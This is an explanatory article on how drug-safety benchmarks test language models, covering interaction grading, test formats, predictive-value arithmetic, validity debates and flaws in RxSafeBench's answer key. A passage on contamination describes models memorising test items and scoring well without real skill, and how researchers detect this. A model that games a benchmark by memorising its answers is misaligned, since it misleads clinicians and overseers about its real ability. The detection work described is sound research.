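# What drug-safety benchmarks can show about language models in clinical use

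## How drug risks are defined and how models are tested on them

A drug-safety benchmark is a set of test cases that measure whether a computer system can recognise when a medicine would be dangerous for a patient. Researchers have built many of them for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a test case, the model may have to decide whether a patient can take two drugs together, or whether poor kidney function rules out a drug. Researchers and developers cite the scores as evidence of whether a model is safe to use in patient care. The strength of that evidence depends on what the cases contain and who decided the correct answers, and both depend on some pharmacology.

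The CDC's *Medication Safety Basics* (2024) counts more than 1.5 million emergency department visits a year in the United States for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. Almost 500,000 of those patients are hospitalized. Better checking could prevent only some of these injuries, because others follow a correct prescription. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (2024), a review for the World Health Organization by Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, pooled 100 studies covering 487,162 patients. About one patient in 20 suffered preventable harm from a medicine, and a quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening. About 53% of the preventable harm arose when someone ordered or prescribed the drug, the stage at which a safety check can still change the order.

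### Interactions, contraindications and severity

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or level of another. For example, the antidepressant fluoxetine blocks CYP2D6, a liver enzyme that helps break down flecainide, a drug that steadies the heart's rhythm. A patient taking both drugs clears flecainide more slowly, so its level in the blood rises above what the prescriber intended, even at the same dose. Too much flecainide can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

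In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the concentration of another. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the concentrations stay the same but the drugs' effects combine. For example, ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and warfarin, a blood thinner, makes any bleeding harder to stop. *Characteristics of CYP3A4-related potential drug-drug interactions in outpatients* reports that roughly 40% of all interactions are pharmacokinetic and that most of these involve the CYP family of enzymes.

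A contraindication is a condition or circumstance of the patient that makes a drug unsafe. It is absolute if the drug must not be given, and relative if a doctor may decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. In Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, the absolute cases include codeine for a child and aminoglycosides (antibiotics that can damage the kidneys) for a patient whose glomerular filtration rate, the usual measure of kidney function, is below 30. The benchmark scores answers to these cases as either safe or unsafe. For cases that call for judgement, such as adjusting blood pressure drugs for someone with chronic kidney disease, it scores answers by how completely they control the risk.

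Drug interactions are also graded by severity. *DART* (2025), which describes an interaction checker built on Italian regulatory documents, uses four grades. "Absent" means no known or clinically meaningful interaction. A minor interaction usually needs no action, a moderate one may need monitoring or a change of dose, and a major one rules out the combination or requires substantial changes to the treatment. Other databases add a letter for what the prescriber should do, from B (no action) through C (monitor) and D (consider changing treatment) to X (avoid the combination).

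A drug interaction's severity grade does not always match the action recommended for it. *Potential drug-drug interactions in hospitalized patients with acute coronary syndrome* reports 2,504 interactions among 371 heart patients at an Egyptian hospital. The database rated 495 of them major, but only 252 of the 2,504 received a grade that calls for more than monitoring (251 a D and one an X), so at least 243 major interactions called for monitoring at most. The right answer for the same pair of drugs can differ between a benchmark that tests whether an interaction is serious and one that tests whether the doctor should change the prescription.

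All 2,504 were potential interactions, meaning the patient was taking two drugs that a database lists as interacting, whether or not the combination had any effect. Actual harm is much rarer. *Factors Associated with the Practice of Assessing Drug–Drug Interactions Among Pharmacists* cites a pooled estimate that 64.9% of hospital inpatients have a potential interaction and 17.2% a clinically evident one. Santos, Macieira and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of clinically manifested drug interactions in hospitalized patients*, counted only interactions that laboratory tests or recorded symptoms confirmed, and estimated an average prevalence of 9.2%. That average is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4% to almost 20%. The ten studies behind it ranged from 1.2% on one general ward to 64% in an intensive care unit.

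Clinicians would want to act on only some of the drug interactions listed in databases, and fewer still cause harm. In *A Clinical Pharmacy Service to Prevent Drug–Drug Interactions and Potentially Inappropriate Medication*, software found 481 interactions in 97 older patients soon after admission. The researchers classed 118 of these, a quarter, as clinically relevant, and eight were contraindicated. A benchmark that counts every database entry as a danger rewards many warnings that would make no difference to a patient.

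### Rule-based checkers and the case for adding language models

Hospitals and pharmacies already run software that looks for these problems. A rule-based checker uses a database of interacting drug pairs that experts have entered, each with a grade and some advice. When a doctor orders a drug, the program translates its name into a code, pairs it with every drug on the patient's current list and looks up each pair. If an entry's grade reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the program shows an alert. Contraindication checks work the same way, with coded diagnoses, allergies, ages and laboratory values in place of the second drug.

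The number of pairs grows faster than the number of drugs. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* drugs, so two drugs make one pair, five make ten and eight make 28. *Mapping the Global Research on Drug–Drug Interactions* gives the chance of at least one potential interaction as about 6% with two drugs, 50% with five and nearly 100% with eight. The growing number of pairs explains most of this rise, since an independent 6% chance for each pair would already give 46% with five drugs and 82% with eight. For an elderly patient taking many drugs, a checker that reports every listed pair will therefore nearly always report something, and, as Santos and colleagues note, prescribers override most interaction alerts. The databases also differ in the evidence they accept, how they grade severity and whether they consider the dose.

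A checker of this kind is dependable because it gives the same answer every time, and someone can trace that answer to an entry. But it can use only information that someone has coded. It would miss a note that the patient "takes something herbal for her mood", which may well refer to St John's wort, a herb that speeds up the removal of many other drugs from the body.

Ong, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* that older predictive systems make little use of free text, transfer poorly between record systems and lack in-depth clinical reasoning. Proponents of language models see an opportunity in these weaknesses. A language model can read free-text notes and switch between tasks without new training, such as from screening for inappropriate sedatives to reviewing all of a frail patient's medicines. Staffing is another consideration,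 as *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) argues that the supply of trained pharmacists, whose prescription checks improve safety, often lags behind demand.

The two technologies can also work in one system. The checker in *DART* feeds summaries of official drug documents to a language model, which then grades every pair of drugs on the patient's list and suggests a dose adjustment or monitoring. Ong and colleagues found 30 studies of generative AI and medication harm up to October 2024, but none had tested its model prospectively in the setting where people would use it. Most of the evidence came from written tests and data already collected.

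### One test item, taken apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For example, *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 questions like those people ask online about two common painkillers. In one, a person has taken 500 mg of paracetamol without enough relief and asks about taking another 500 mg.

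In one question, a person has taken a first dose of a drug and found its effect disappointing. The model must say whether a second dose is allowed by answering YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS. The benchmark counts AMBIGUOUS as correct because product labels set a minimum interval between doses and the person has not said when they took the first one. To produce the answer key, two annotators independently answered all 230 questions using such labels and a shared guide, and they agreed on 222.

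The researchers ask the model each question five times and give credit if its most common answer matches the key. Accuracy is the percentage of the 230 questions the model gets right. The model also writes a sentence or two of explanation, but this does not affect its accuracy. NO is the right answer to 114 of the questions, so a program that always answered NO would score 49.6%. For this reason, Kousar and colleagues also report a false approval rate, which is the share of doses forbidden by the key that the model permits. This rate can differ greatly between models with the same accuracy.

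### Five formats

The simplest format is drug-pair classification, in which a model is given two drug names, with no patient details, and must classify the pair, for example by the severity of the interaction. These test sets can be very large because the answers come from an existing database. The version of the DDInter severity set used in *Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning* (2026) contains 177,352 pairs of 1,603 drugs in four classes. That paper uses the set with specialised prediction networks, but researchers have also asked chatbots the same kind of question, using a commercial database as the answer key.

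Multiple-choice tests describe a patient, usually in a vignette, a short written case invented or edited for the test. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present one such test, MedPIC-Bench, in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They started with published prescribing rules, including the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that older adults should generally avoid. They turned each rule into a record of the drug, the patients the rule covers, the recommended action and the exceptions. Scripts then generated 467 questions from these records, taking the wrong options from other drugs in the same tables or from common drugs that do not trigger the rule. Experts checked every question. Some questions come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as the patient's age, so that the rule applies to only one of the two cases. A model earns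 credit only if it selects exactly the right set of options.

In a free-text test, the model writes an answer as it would for a doctor, with no options to choose from. A grader then compares the answer with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid. CSEDB, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 2,069 open questions from 26 clinical departments, and 32 specialist physicians developed and reviewed them. It has 30 marking criteria, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness, with more weight on those where a mistake could do more harm. A person or program must decide whether a sentence meets a criterion, which adds a source of error that multiple choice does not have.

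In a simulated consultation, the model must also find out what it needs to know. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeriMedBench, in which each case opens with a description of an older patient who has several diseases, but omits the facts that could change the decision. The model may ask up to three questions, and a simulated patient reveals only what each question touches on. The model must then commit to a plan that states what to give, what to avoid, where to be cautious and what to use instead.

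In the last format, the model reviews a real patient's medical record and a clinician judges the result. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, did this with 277 patients from England's National Health Service. This sample is much smaller than the set of 177,352 drug pairs because an expert had to review every case.

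### Explicit and implicit risk

Test formats differ in how much of the risk they state. A risk is explicit when the text given to the model names every element of it, as in "A patient on fluoxetine is about to start flecainide; is this safe?" Answering correctly still requires knowing that the two drugs interact, but the question already identifies them.

An implicit risk is one the model must infer from other facts, find in a long record or uncover by asking. The same danger becomes implicit if the vignette mentions only "a tablet for depression that slows the removal of some heart drugs", if fluoxetine appears only in one line of a two-year-old letter, or if the patient never brings it up. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit risks and includes both in its generated consultations. Drug-pair tests can contain only explicit risks. GeriMedBench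 is designed to withhold decisive facts, and real records are not organized to make such facts easy to find.

### Counting right and wrong warnings

A system that flags unsafe prescriptions can fail by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged. In an invented example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reviews 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are unsafe. It would flag 45 of the unsafe prescriptions and 95 of the 950 safe ones.

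| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prescriptions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe prescriptions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model catches 45 of the 50 problems, but only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. This share is the positive predictive value. It reflects what a doctor experiences, since the doctor sees the flags and not the 855 prescriptions the model correctly left unflagged. Overall accuracy is not useful here because the model gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 950 right.

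Positive predictive value falls when the problem is rare, even if the model stays exactly the same. With *p* for the share of prescriptions that are unsafe, it equals

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Benchmarks tend to have a high *p* because their makers want to study unsafe cases. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 scenarios that each pair a patient profile with a prescription, and 53.2% of them are unsafe. On that mixture, 91% of the flags raised by the imaginary model above would be correct. The paper reports recall (another name for sensitivity) and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity). To work out what share of warnings would be correct in a particular clinic, a reader has to supply that clinic's own *p*.

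## Three views of what a benchmark score shows

Researchers disagree about what it means for patients when a model catches 95% of the dangerous prescriptions in a benchmark. Some treat a score on a well-built benchmark as direct evidence of safety. Others think the score has no settled meaning until someone has checked that the benchmark measures what its makers claim. The most demanding critics want evidence from use with real patients before any hospital or pharmacy relies on the model.

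### Benchmarks as direct evidence of safety

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, presents a benchmark based on 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Physicians altered each case so that nobody could recognise the patient. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should leave the advice unchanged, for a total of 1,100 test cases. Three physicians rated every plausible action in a case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by the harm that taking or omitting it would cause. Wu and colleagues want automated safety audits of this kind, and expect that they "may become standardized in the regulatory clearance" of software that advises clinicians.

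Part of their argument is that the worst errors are rare. Suppose a lethal combination turns up once in 10,000 prescriptions. Someone who reviews a model's advice on 1,000 real prescriptions has about a 10% chance of seeing that combination, and one case would reveal little. A benchmark can include fifty such cases. Large drug-pair tests such as DDInter also include many pairs that a single clinic would never see.

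A benchmark also gives every model the same cases, so no model looks worse because its patients were sicker. It can also ask one model the same question many times. Wang and colleagues did this with 60 cases from CSEDB, their set of open clinical questions, collecting ten answers to each. Counting only the worst answer drawn for each case, DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 when they drew one to three answers, but about 0.4 when they used all ten. A doctor who asks once may get that worst answer. A trial could not treat the same patient ten times, or leave a lethal prescription in place to test whether the model detects it.

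Benchmarks can also keep pace with new models, provided that a program can do the grading. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares a model released in March 2026 with its successor, released in May. A trial of the first model that enrolled its first patient in March would have been studying a superseded model within two months. In NOHARM, language models pick out the actions in each answer and match them to the specialists' ratings. Wu and colleagues checked this grading against the judgements of three physicians, measuring agreement with kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 between the program and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians themselves. Automated grading let the researchers test 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering.

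Wu and colleagues argue that rejecting a model because of its remaining errors does not make the patient safe, since the patient still depends on an unaided doctor or waits for a specialist. They therefore scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, and found more potential for harm than with any model they tested. This is a low standard, though, because in the consultations behind these cases the doctor had asked a specialist and received a reply. Doing nothing is a fair comparison where patients wait months for a specialist, but much less so where an answer comes back in a day or two.

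Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for CSEDB, which they say provides "a scientific basis for model optimization and regulatory approval". They present it as a stress test of clinical decisions, not an exam to pass. The journal version, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, describes the aim as "bridging laboratory evaluation and clinical deployment". A regulator would have reasons for caution. Nine authors work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the model that came first by a wide margin. On fatal drug interactions, MedGPT scored 0.99, while no general-purpose model scored above 0.67. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models compared, also did the grading. The ranking may still be right, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the test before a regulator bases an approval on it.

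OpenAI has made different claims for HealthBench, its own health benchmark, at different times. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and a model grades the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company said scores should reflect real-world impact. Karan Singhal, who runs its health AI team, said the benchmark would give healthcare organisations "high-quality evidence" about uses and limitations. OpenAI (2026) was more guarded when it announced a product line for hospitals. It warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as percentage accuracy", and it also cited a study with the clinic operator Penda Health, in which an AI assistant reduced errors in routine primary care.

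OpenAI has since added other kinds of evidence. Physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing model answers with answers written by other physicians. OpenAI also runs automatic monitors on live health conversations, and reports that the share of responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Before the launch of a version for clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. If each conversation counted once, about 28 fell short, but the percentage doesn't show how serious those failures were, which could range from a missing caveat to a lethal dose. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models, but they show that it does not rest its case for safety on HealthBench alone.

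### Validating the benchmark first

A benchmark can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long ago when testing for intelligence and depression, which they could not measure directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical benchmarks have the same problem. The model is the test-taker, and "clinical reasoning" or "medication safety" is the hidden trait, which psychologists call a construct. A researcher who says that a model reasons like a physician is drawing an inference from a score, and that inference needs support.

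Alaa and colleagues borrow a theory that goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which distinguished criterion, content and construct validity. Alaa and colleagues explain these three types with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures how severe a person's depression is.

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test. For the Beck inventory, researchers have compared scores with psychiatric diagnoses made at about the same time, and have checked whether answers to its question on suicide predict later attempts. For a drug-safety benchmark, the natural outcome is accuracy on real prescriptions. Researchers could score a dozen models on the benchmark, have each review the same patient records, and check whether the models with higher benchmark scores also reviewed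 the records more accurately.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions represent the whole field it is meant to cover. A test can predict well even if it leaves out much of that field. A 1982 examination of the Beck Depression Inventory found that it fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered two, and left out agitation. Coverage is fairly easy to check in medicine because standard vocabularies already list drugs, diseases and laboratory tests, and hospital records show how often each occurs. A benchmark consisting only of drug pairs would fail this check as a test of general medication safety, because it would leave out kidney disease, pregnancy and allergy.

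Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues frame it as a question of what accounts for the differences between scores. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability and should not depend much on unrelated traits. On CSEDB, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.01 on fatal drug interactions and 0.10 on diagnosing common conditions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.86 on the same diagnostic task. Ignorance of common illnesses is unlikely to explain Claude's low diagnostic score, because general models of that generation did well on licensing exam questions. The length of its answers, the Chinese clinical setting of the questions or the grader's stylistic preferences may also have affected its scores. Until someone separates these influences, a hospital cannot tell how much of the gap between the models comes from differences in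 their knowledge of drugs.

Samuel Messick, a later theorist of testing, argued that construct validity includes the other two, so predicting an outcome and covering the field are both evidence for a single judgement about what the score means. He also thought this judgement had to consider what happens when people act on the scores.

Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, turned the idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down the conclusion they intend to draw and the decision they will base on it. They then list every step from the test answers to that decision and look for evidence for each, starting with the weakest. The steps typically go from the answers to a score, from the score to performance on all questions of that kind, from there to performance outside the test, and then to a decision.

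Kane and others speak of validating an interpretation of a score rather than the test itself, because the same score may support one conclusion but not another. MedPIC-Bench, whose questions are built from prescribing rules, is an example. If a model does very well on it, the conclusion that the model can apply published prescribing rules to short cases needs little more than a correct answer key and enough questions. The conclusion that a nursing home can let the model review its residents' drugs needs much more, including evidence that the model finds the relevant facts in untidy records and that the staff act on its advice.

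The same reasoning explains why an exam that is valid for doctors may not be valid for models. A doctor who passes the United States licensing exam has also spent years on hospital wards, so a good score usually comes with skills that the exam doesn't test. Researchers have checked this by comparing doctors' scores with their later careers. A model can pass the exam without those skills, and Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason to assume these exams serve the same purpose" for models. When they compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data, they found significant gaps in validity.

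In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this work the makers of 56 medical benchmarks had done. They drew up MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, data, scoring method, evidence of validity and upkeep. The criteria include whether medical experts took part, whether anyone validated the reference answers, and whether the benchmark tests a model's ability to express uncertainty. A language model proposed a score for each benchmark on every criterion, from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met), and three researchers corrected the scores. Of the benchmarks, 98% stated their objectives, but half did not align with any formal medical standard, such as the international codes for diseases. In addition, 45% did not include safety and fairness in their design, and 55% had no clear process for auditing the data or having experts review it.

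The worst result concerned contamination, which occurs when a model has read the test questions during training. Of the 56 benchmarks, 49 did not address it. How much this matters again depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A model that has memorised a public interaction database knows those interactions, so its score on them is fair evidence of knowledge. But if it has memorised vignettes and their answers, it may still fail on a patient whose details differ. Wu and colleagues kept part of NOHARM private for this reason. They had two models memorise the public cases, and both then did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. A large gap between public and private scores would therefore reveal that a model had learned the answers, and none of the models in their comparison showed such a gap.

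MedCheck has limits. Chen and colleagues worked from public documents, so they counted a check as missing if a benchmark's makers had carried it out but never described it. Aligning with disease codes also seems less important for a test of drug pairs than for a test of diagnosis. And a benchmark with clean data and good documentation could meet almost every criterion and still fail to predict how a model handles real prescriptions, which has to be checked against real prescriptions.

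### Evidence from real patients and real use

Such comparisons are scarce because few researchers have tested language models on real patient data. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) covers 519 studies that appeared between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The others used exam questions, invented cases or questions from experts. While 44.5% of the studies tested medical knowledge, only one (0.2%) tested writing prescriptions, specifically to prevent kidney stones. Almost all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2% checked whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right.

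Bedi and colleagues liken this to "assessing a car's performance with multiple-choice questions before certifying it for road use". They want regulators to require real patient data in evaluations of these tools. They also point out that drugs and medical devices have public databases for reporting harm, but that nothing similar existed for failures of AI systems at the time of the review.

The 5% has become the standard figure in this debate, but it may be too low. The reviewers sorted most studies by title and abstract, with GPT-4's help, and may have missed real data that only the full text mentioned. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models over five years and found that 40% used hospital data. Influential papers may use real data more often, or the two teams may have defined it differently. Studies still favor question answering, however. *Evaluation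 Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of 157 studies of models that consult outside sources, found that 89 tested clinical question answering.

Two drug-interaction studies described by Ong and colleagues suggest that models may perform differently on real prescriptions than on listed drug pairs. In one, ChatGPT was right about 39 of 40 drug pairs. In the other, Google's Bard screened prescriptions from a hospital's files, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of Lexicomp, a commercial interaction database. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 for the level of risk and 0.02 for severity. The studies tested different models on different judgements, so the use of real prescriptions may explain only part of the difference in results.

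Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to audit AI, argued with colleagues in NEJM AI in 2025 that medical exam benchmarks distract the field. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji said that people had based their expectations on exam results and that this "optimism is now translating into deployments". The less a test resembles the situation in which people will use the system, the harder it is to foresee how the system will fail. On Raji's account, researchers chose exams largely because the questions were easy to obtain.

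Some effects appear only when people use a system. Bedi and colleagues cite a trial of software that drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used it only 20% of the time on average, and although their burnout scores improved, they saved no time. A benchmark that rated the quality of the drafts would not have measured any of this. Real data and real use are different requirements, because a model can review last year's patient records without anyone acting on what it writes.

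These critics do not demand evidence from real use alone. Raji also wants better benchmarks, built from what clinicians type during pilots and from hospitals' accounts of how they use AI. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) compares judging a model by exam results to judging someone's driving by a written test on traffic rules. The comparison also supports keeping the written test, because licensing authorities use it to turn away people who do not know the rules before they endanger anyone on the road.

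The written test also helps answer a question Kucharski raises in *Benchmark bickering*. After OpenEvidence announced that its system had scored 100% on the United States licensing exam, many people shared the news as proof of its ability. Kucharski asks whether people would have treated a bad result as a weakness or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative. It is consistent to give bad scores more weight than good ones. A system that advises on prescriptions has to know the major interactions, so one that does not is unfit for the work, however well it writes. But knowing them is only one of several requirements. This reasoning holds only if the answer key is right and the questions are fair, and a developer with a poor score is likely to dispute both.

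### From a score to a safer patient

The people behind these arguments overlap. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, co-wrote both NOHARM and the review by Bedi and colleagues, and Raji co-wrote the paper by Alaa and colleagues. These researchers can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about how much they can conclude from a score without collecting new evidence.

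Kane's procedure helps locate the disagreement. If a model correctly marks the combination of fluoxetine and flecainide as dangerous in a drug-pair test, five things must be true for that answer to be evidence about a patient's safety.

| Link | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key | The combination is dangerous enough to act on | The source lists an interaction that clinicians can safely ignore |
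| Knowledge | The model knows the interaction however someone words the question | It memorised the item or guessed |
| Recognition in context | The model notices both drugs in a patient's record | Fluoxetine appears only in an old letter |
| Right action | The model recommends a suitable alternative or monitoring | It advises stopping flecainide with nothing to replace it |
| Effect on patients | The prescriber changes the order and the patient avoids harm | The prescriber dismisses the warning along with many others |

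Losses at each link compound. In an invented example, a model knows 95% of the dangerous interactions in a test. It notices 80% of those when they are buried in real records, gives the right advice on 90% of the ones it notices, and prescribers follow half of that advice. Prescribers then correct 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 34%, of the dangerous interactions. The 95% is accurate, but it measures only whether the model knows the interactions. The calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms.

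Wu and colleagues try to build the middle links into the benchmark. They draw their cases from real questions doctors asked and score actions, so they treat a score as evidence about everything up to the right action. In calculating harm rates, they assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly as written. They tested the last link separately, in a randomized study of 101 physicians who wrote treatment plans for the same cases, though the study involved no patients.

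Alaa and colleagues disagree with them about recognition in context. Realistic cases give reason to hope that a benchmark predicts performance on real records, but that prediction has to be tested against such records. If it holds, a new model's score could replace a new study of patient records, which would preserve much of the speed that makes benchmarks attractive.

Someone who insists on evidence from real use would reject that substitution. On this view, a validated benchmark can help people choose which models to try, but the last two links depend on the particular system, the clinic and the people who work there, so only observation in that setting can establish them. The disagreement with Alaa and colleagues is about whether validation on the models researchers studied carries over to later ones. Alaa and colleagues' own argument about licensing exams gives some reason for doubt.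 Those exams were informative about doctors, but the link between score and skill weakened when language models took them. A benchmark validated on one generation of models could lose its meaning in the same way if the next generation reaches its answers differently, so researchers would have to repeat the validation periodically.

All of these positions depend on the first link. Even in a study on real patients, someone must decide which of the model's warnings were right, and an error in that judgement makes the result unreliable, just as a wrong answer key does for a benchmark.

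## Whether the answer keys are right

Most of the models tested on RxSafeBench's drug-interaction questions scored below chance. Zhao and colleagues, who built the benchmark, take the low scores as a sign that language models handle medication risks badly, especially risks that a conversation only implies. They may be right, but a model can also score below chance because the answer key marks the wrong drug as correct, and the way they produced the key gives some reason to suspect this error.

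### How RxSafeBench arrives at its answers

Zhao and colleagues collected drug information from medical websites into a database, RxRisk DB, which holds 6,725 contraindications, 28,781 drug interactions and 14,906 pairings of a drug with a condition it treats. Each test case starts from one drug, a condition it treats and one of the drug's listed risks. A language model then writes a conversation between a doctor and a patient that includes all three.

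The model under test reads the conversation and chooses among three drugs. One is unrelated to the patient's symptoms. Another is the drug the case started from, which treats the symptoms but carries the planted risk. The third, listed as correct in the answer key, treats the same condition without that risk.

Zhao and colleagues looked up every drug that treats the condition and regarded it as safe if its database entry did not contain the planted risk. No clinician chose which drug was correct. The rule ignores every other risk, so a drug that is dangerous because of the patient's age would still pass. It may also depend on wording. Suppose a patient on warfarin has joint pain and the case started from ibuprofen. Naproxen, a close relative of ibuprofen, also makes bleeding more likely. If its entry warned against "anticoagulants" and a program searched only for "warfarin", the answer key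 would list naproxen as correct.

At this stage there were about 6,000 cases, roughly four for each of 1,514 conditions. GPT-4 scored each case on its realism, dialogue and choice of drugs, and the two best cases for each condition went into the benchmark. The final set has 2,443 cases, of which 1,063 test contraindications and 1,380 test interactions.

GPT-4's scoring was also the only check on the key. One criterion was whether the correct drug suits the condition "without causing harmful interactions or contraindications". But Zhao and colleagues describe no minimum score, so if a condition had only two cases, both would have been kept even if they were poor. The front page of their code repository mentions "multi-stage expert filtering", but the paper describes no human reviewers. Hou and colleagues, who compare several medication benchmarks with their own, list RxSafeBench as lacking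 full expert validation.

### Scores below guessing

| Model | Contraindications (%) | Interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 37.54 | 26.38 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.24 | 28.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.60 | 22.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.02 | 23.71 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 45.98 | 27.10 |
| GPT-4 | 42.90 | 30.36 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.81 | 29.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.27 | 38.12 |
| Average | 44.17 | 28.18 |

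With three options, random guessing scores 33.3% on average. Over 1,380 questions, that score varies little by chance, with a standard error of √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 1,380), or about 1.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.27% on interactions, almost nine standard errors below guessing. Seven of the eight models scored below 33.3%, although GPT-4 was only a little more than two standard errors below.

Random guessing is also a low baseline for this test. A model that knew which drugs treat which conditions, but nothing about their risks, would discard the unrelated drug and pick one of the other two at random, scoring about 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than that on contraindications, but no model came close to 50% on interactions. If the models reliably rejected the unrelated drug, they chose the risky one in about 72% of the interaction cases on average.

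Zhao and colleagues seem to have scored some models on fewer questions than others. In ophthalmology, most of the interaction percentages are fractions of 36 cases, but Llama-3.1-8B's 19.05% fits only four out of 21. They do not explain the difference, which could come from answers that a program failed to read. But even if Llama-3.1-8B had been scored on only half of the interaction questions, its 22.27% would still be about six standard errors below the score expected from guessing.

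### Bad choices or a bad key

To score this far below chance, a model has to choose the risky drug more often than it would by guessing. The way Zhao and colleagues made the cases may be one cause. They built each conversation from the risky drug and a condition it treats, so the symptoms are likely to fit that drug well, and the doctor in the conversation may already be leaning towards it. A model that goes along with the conversation will then choose that drug. That would be a failing in a system meant to catch doctors' mistakes, but it would not show that the model lacks information about the interaction.

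Errors in the answer key could have a similar effect. If the supposedly safe drug carries the same risk as the other, neither is safer, and a well-informed model should score about 50% on such cases. Its score would fall below that only if the key marked the better drug as the wrong choice. This could happen when the listed interaction is trivial and the "risky" drug is the standard treatment. Zhao and colleagues describe no severity grades in their database, so an interaction that calls for an extra blood test may count as much as one that could kill.

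Errors in the key probably can't explain the whole shortfall. A model with perfect judgement would score 38.12% only if the key were wrong in about 62% of the cases. The way the conversations favour one drug therefore seems likely to account for much of the shortfall, but how much is unknown. Neither the paper nor the repository's front page reports which wrong option the models chose. Even knowing this would settle only part of the question, since both explanations predict that models would choose the risky drug. Having pharmacists answer a few hundred of the questions without seeing the key would be more informative, as would rewriting the conversations so that they no longer favour one drug.

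GPT-4 both filtered the cases and took the test. The filtering does not seem to have selected questions that were easy for it, because it scored only 42.90% on contraindications, below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 had assessed whether the correct drug was appropriate in every case, yet it chose that drug in under a third of the interaction cases. Either its assessments were too lenient, or it could recognise a safe drug when shown one but could not select one itself.

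All eight models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, and the repository's leaderboard lists the same eight. Newer models have done much better on tests with keys that experts checked. For example, Hou and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80.7% of MedPIC-Bench's questions correctly. MedPIC-Bench is a different test, so this result does not show what Gemini would score on RxSafeBench, but RxSafeBench's figures are still poor evidence about the models that hospitals could buy in late 2026.

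### How far interaction databases disagree

Like other benchmarks, RxSafeBench takes its answers from a database. This is risky because the established databases differ widely in which interactions they list. *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) found that only 5% of 8.6 million interacting pairs of drug products appeared in all three databases, and 79% appeared in just one.

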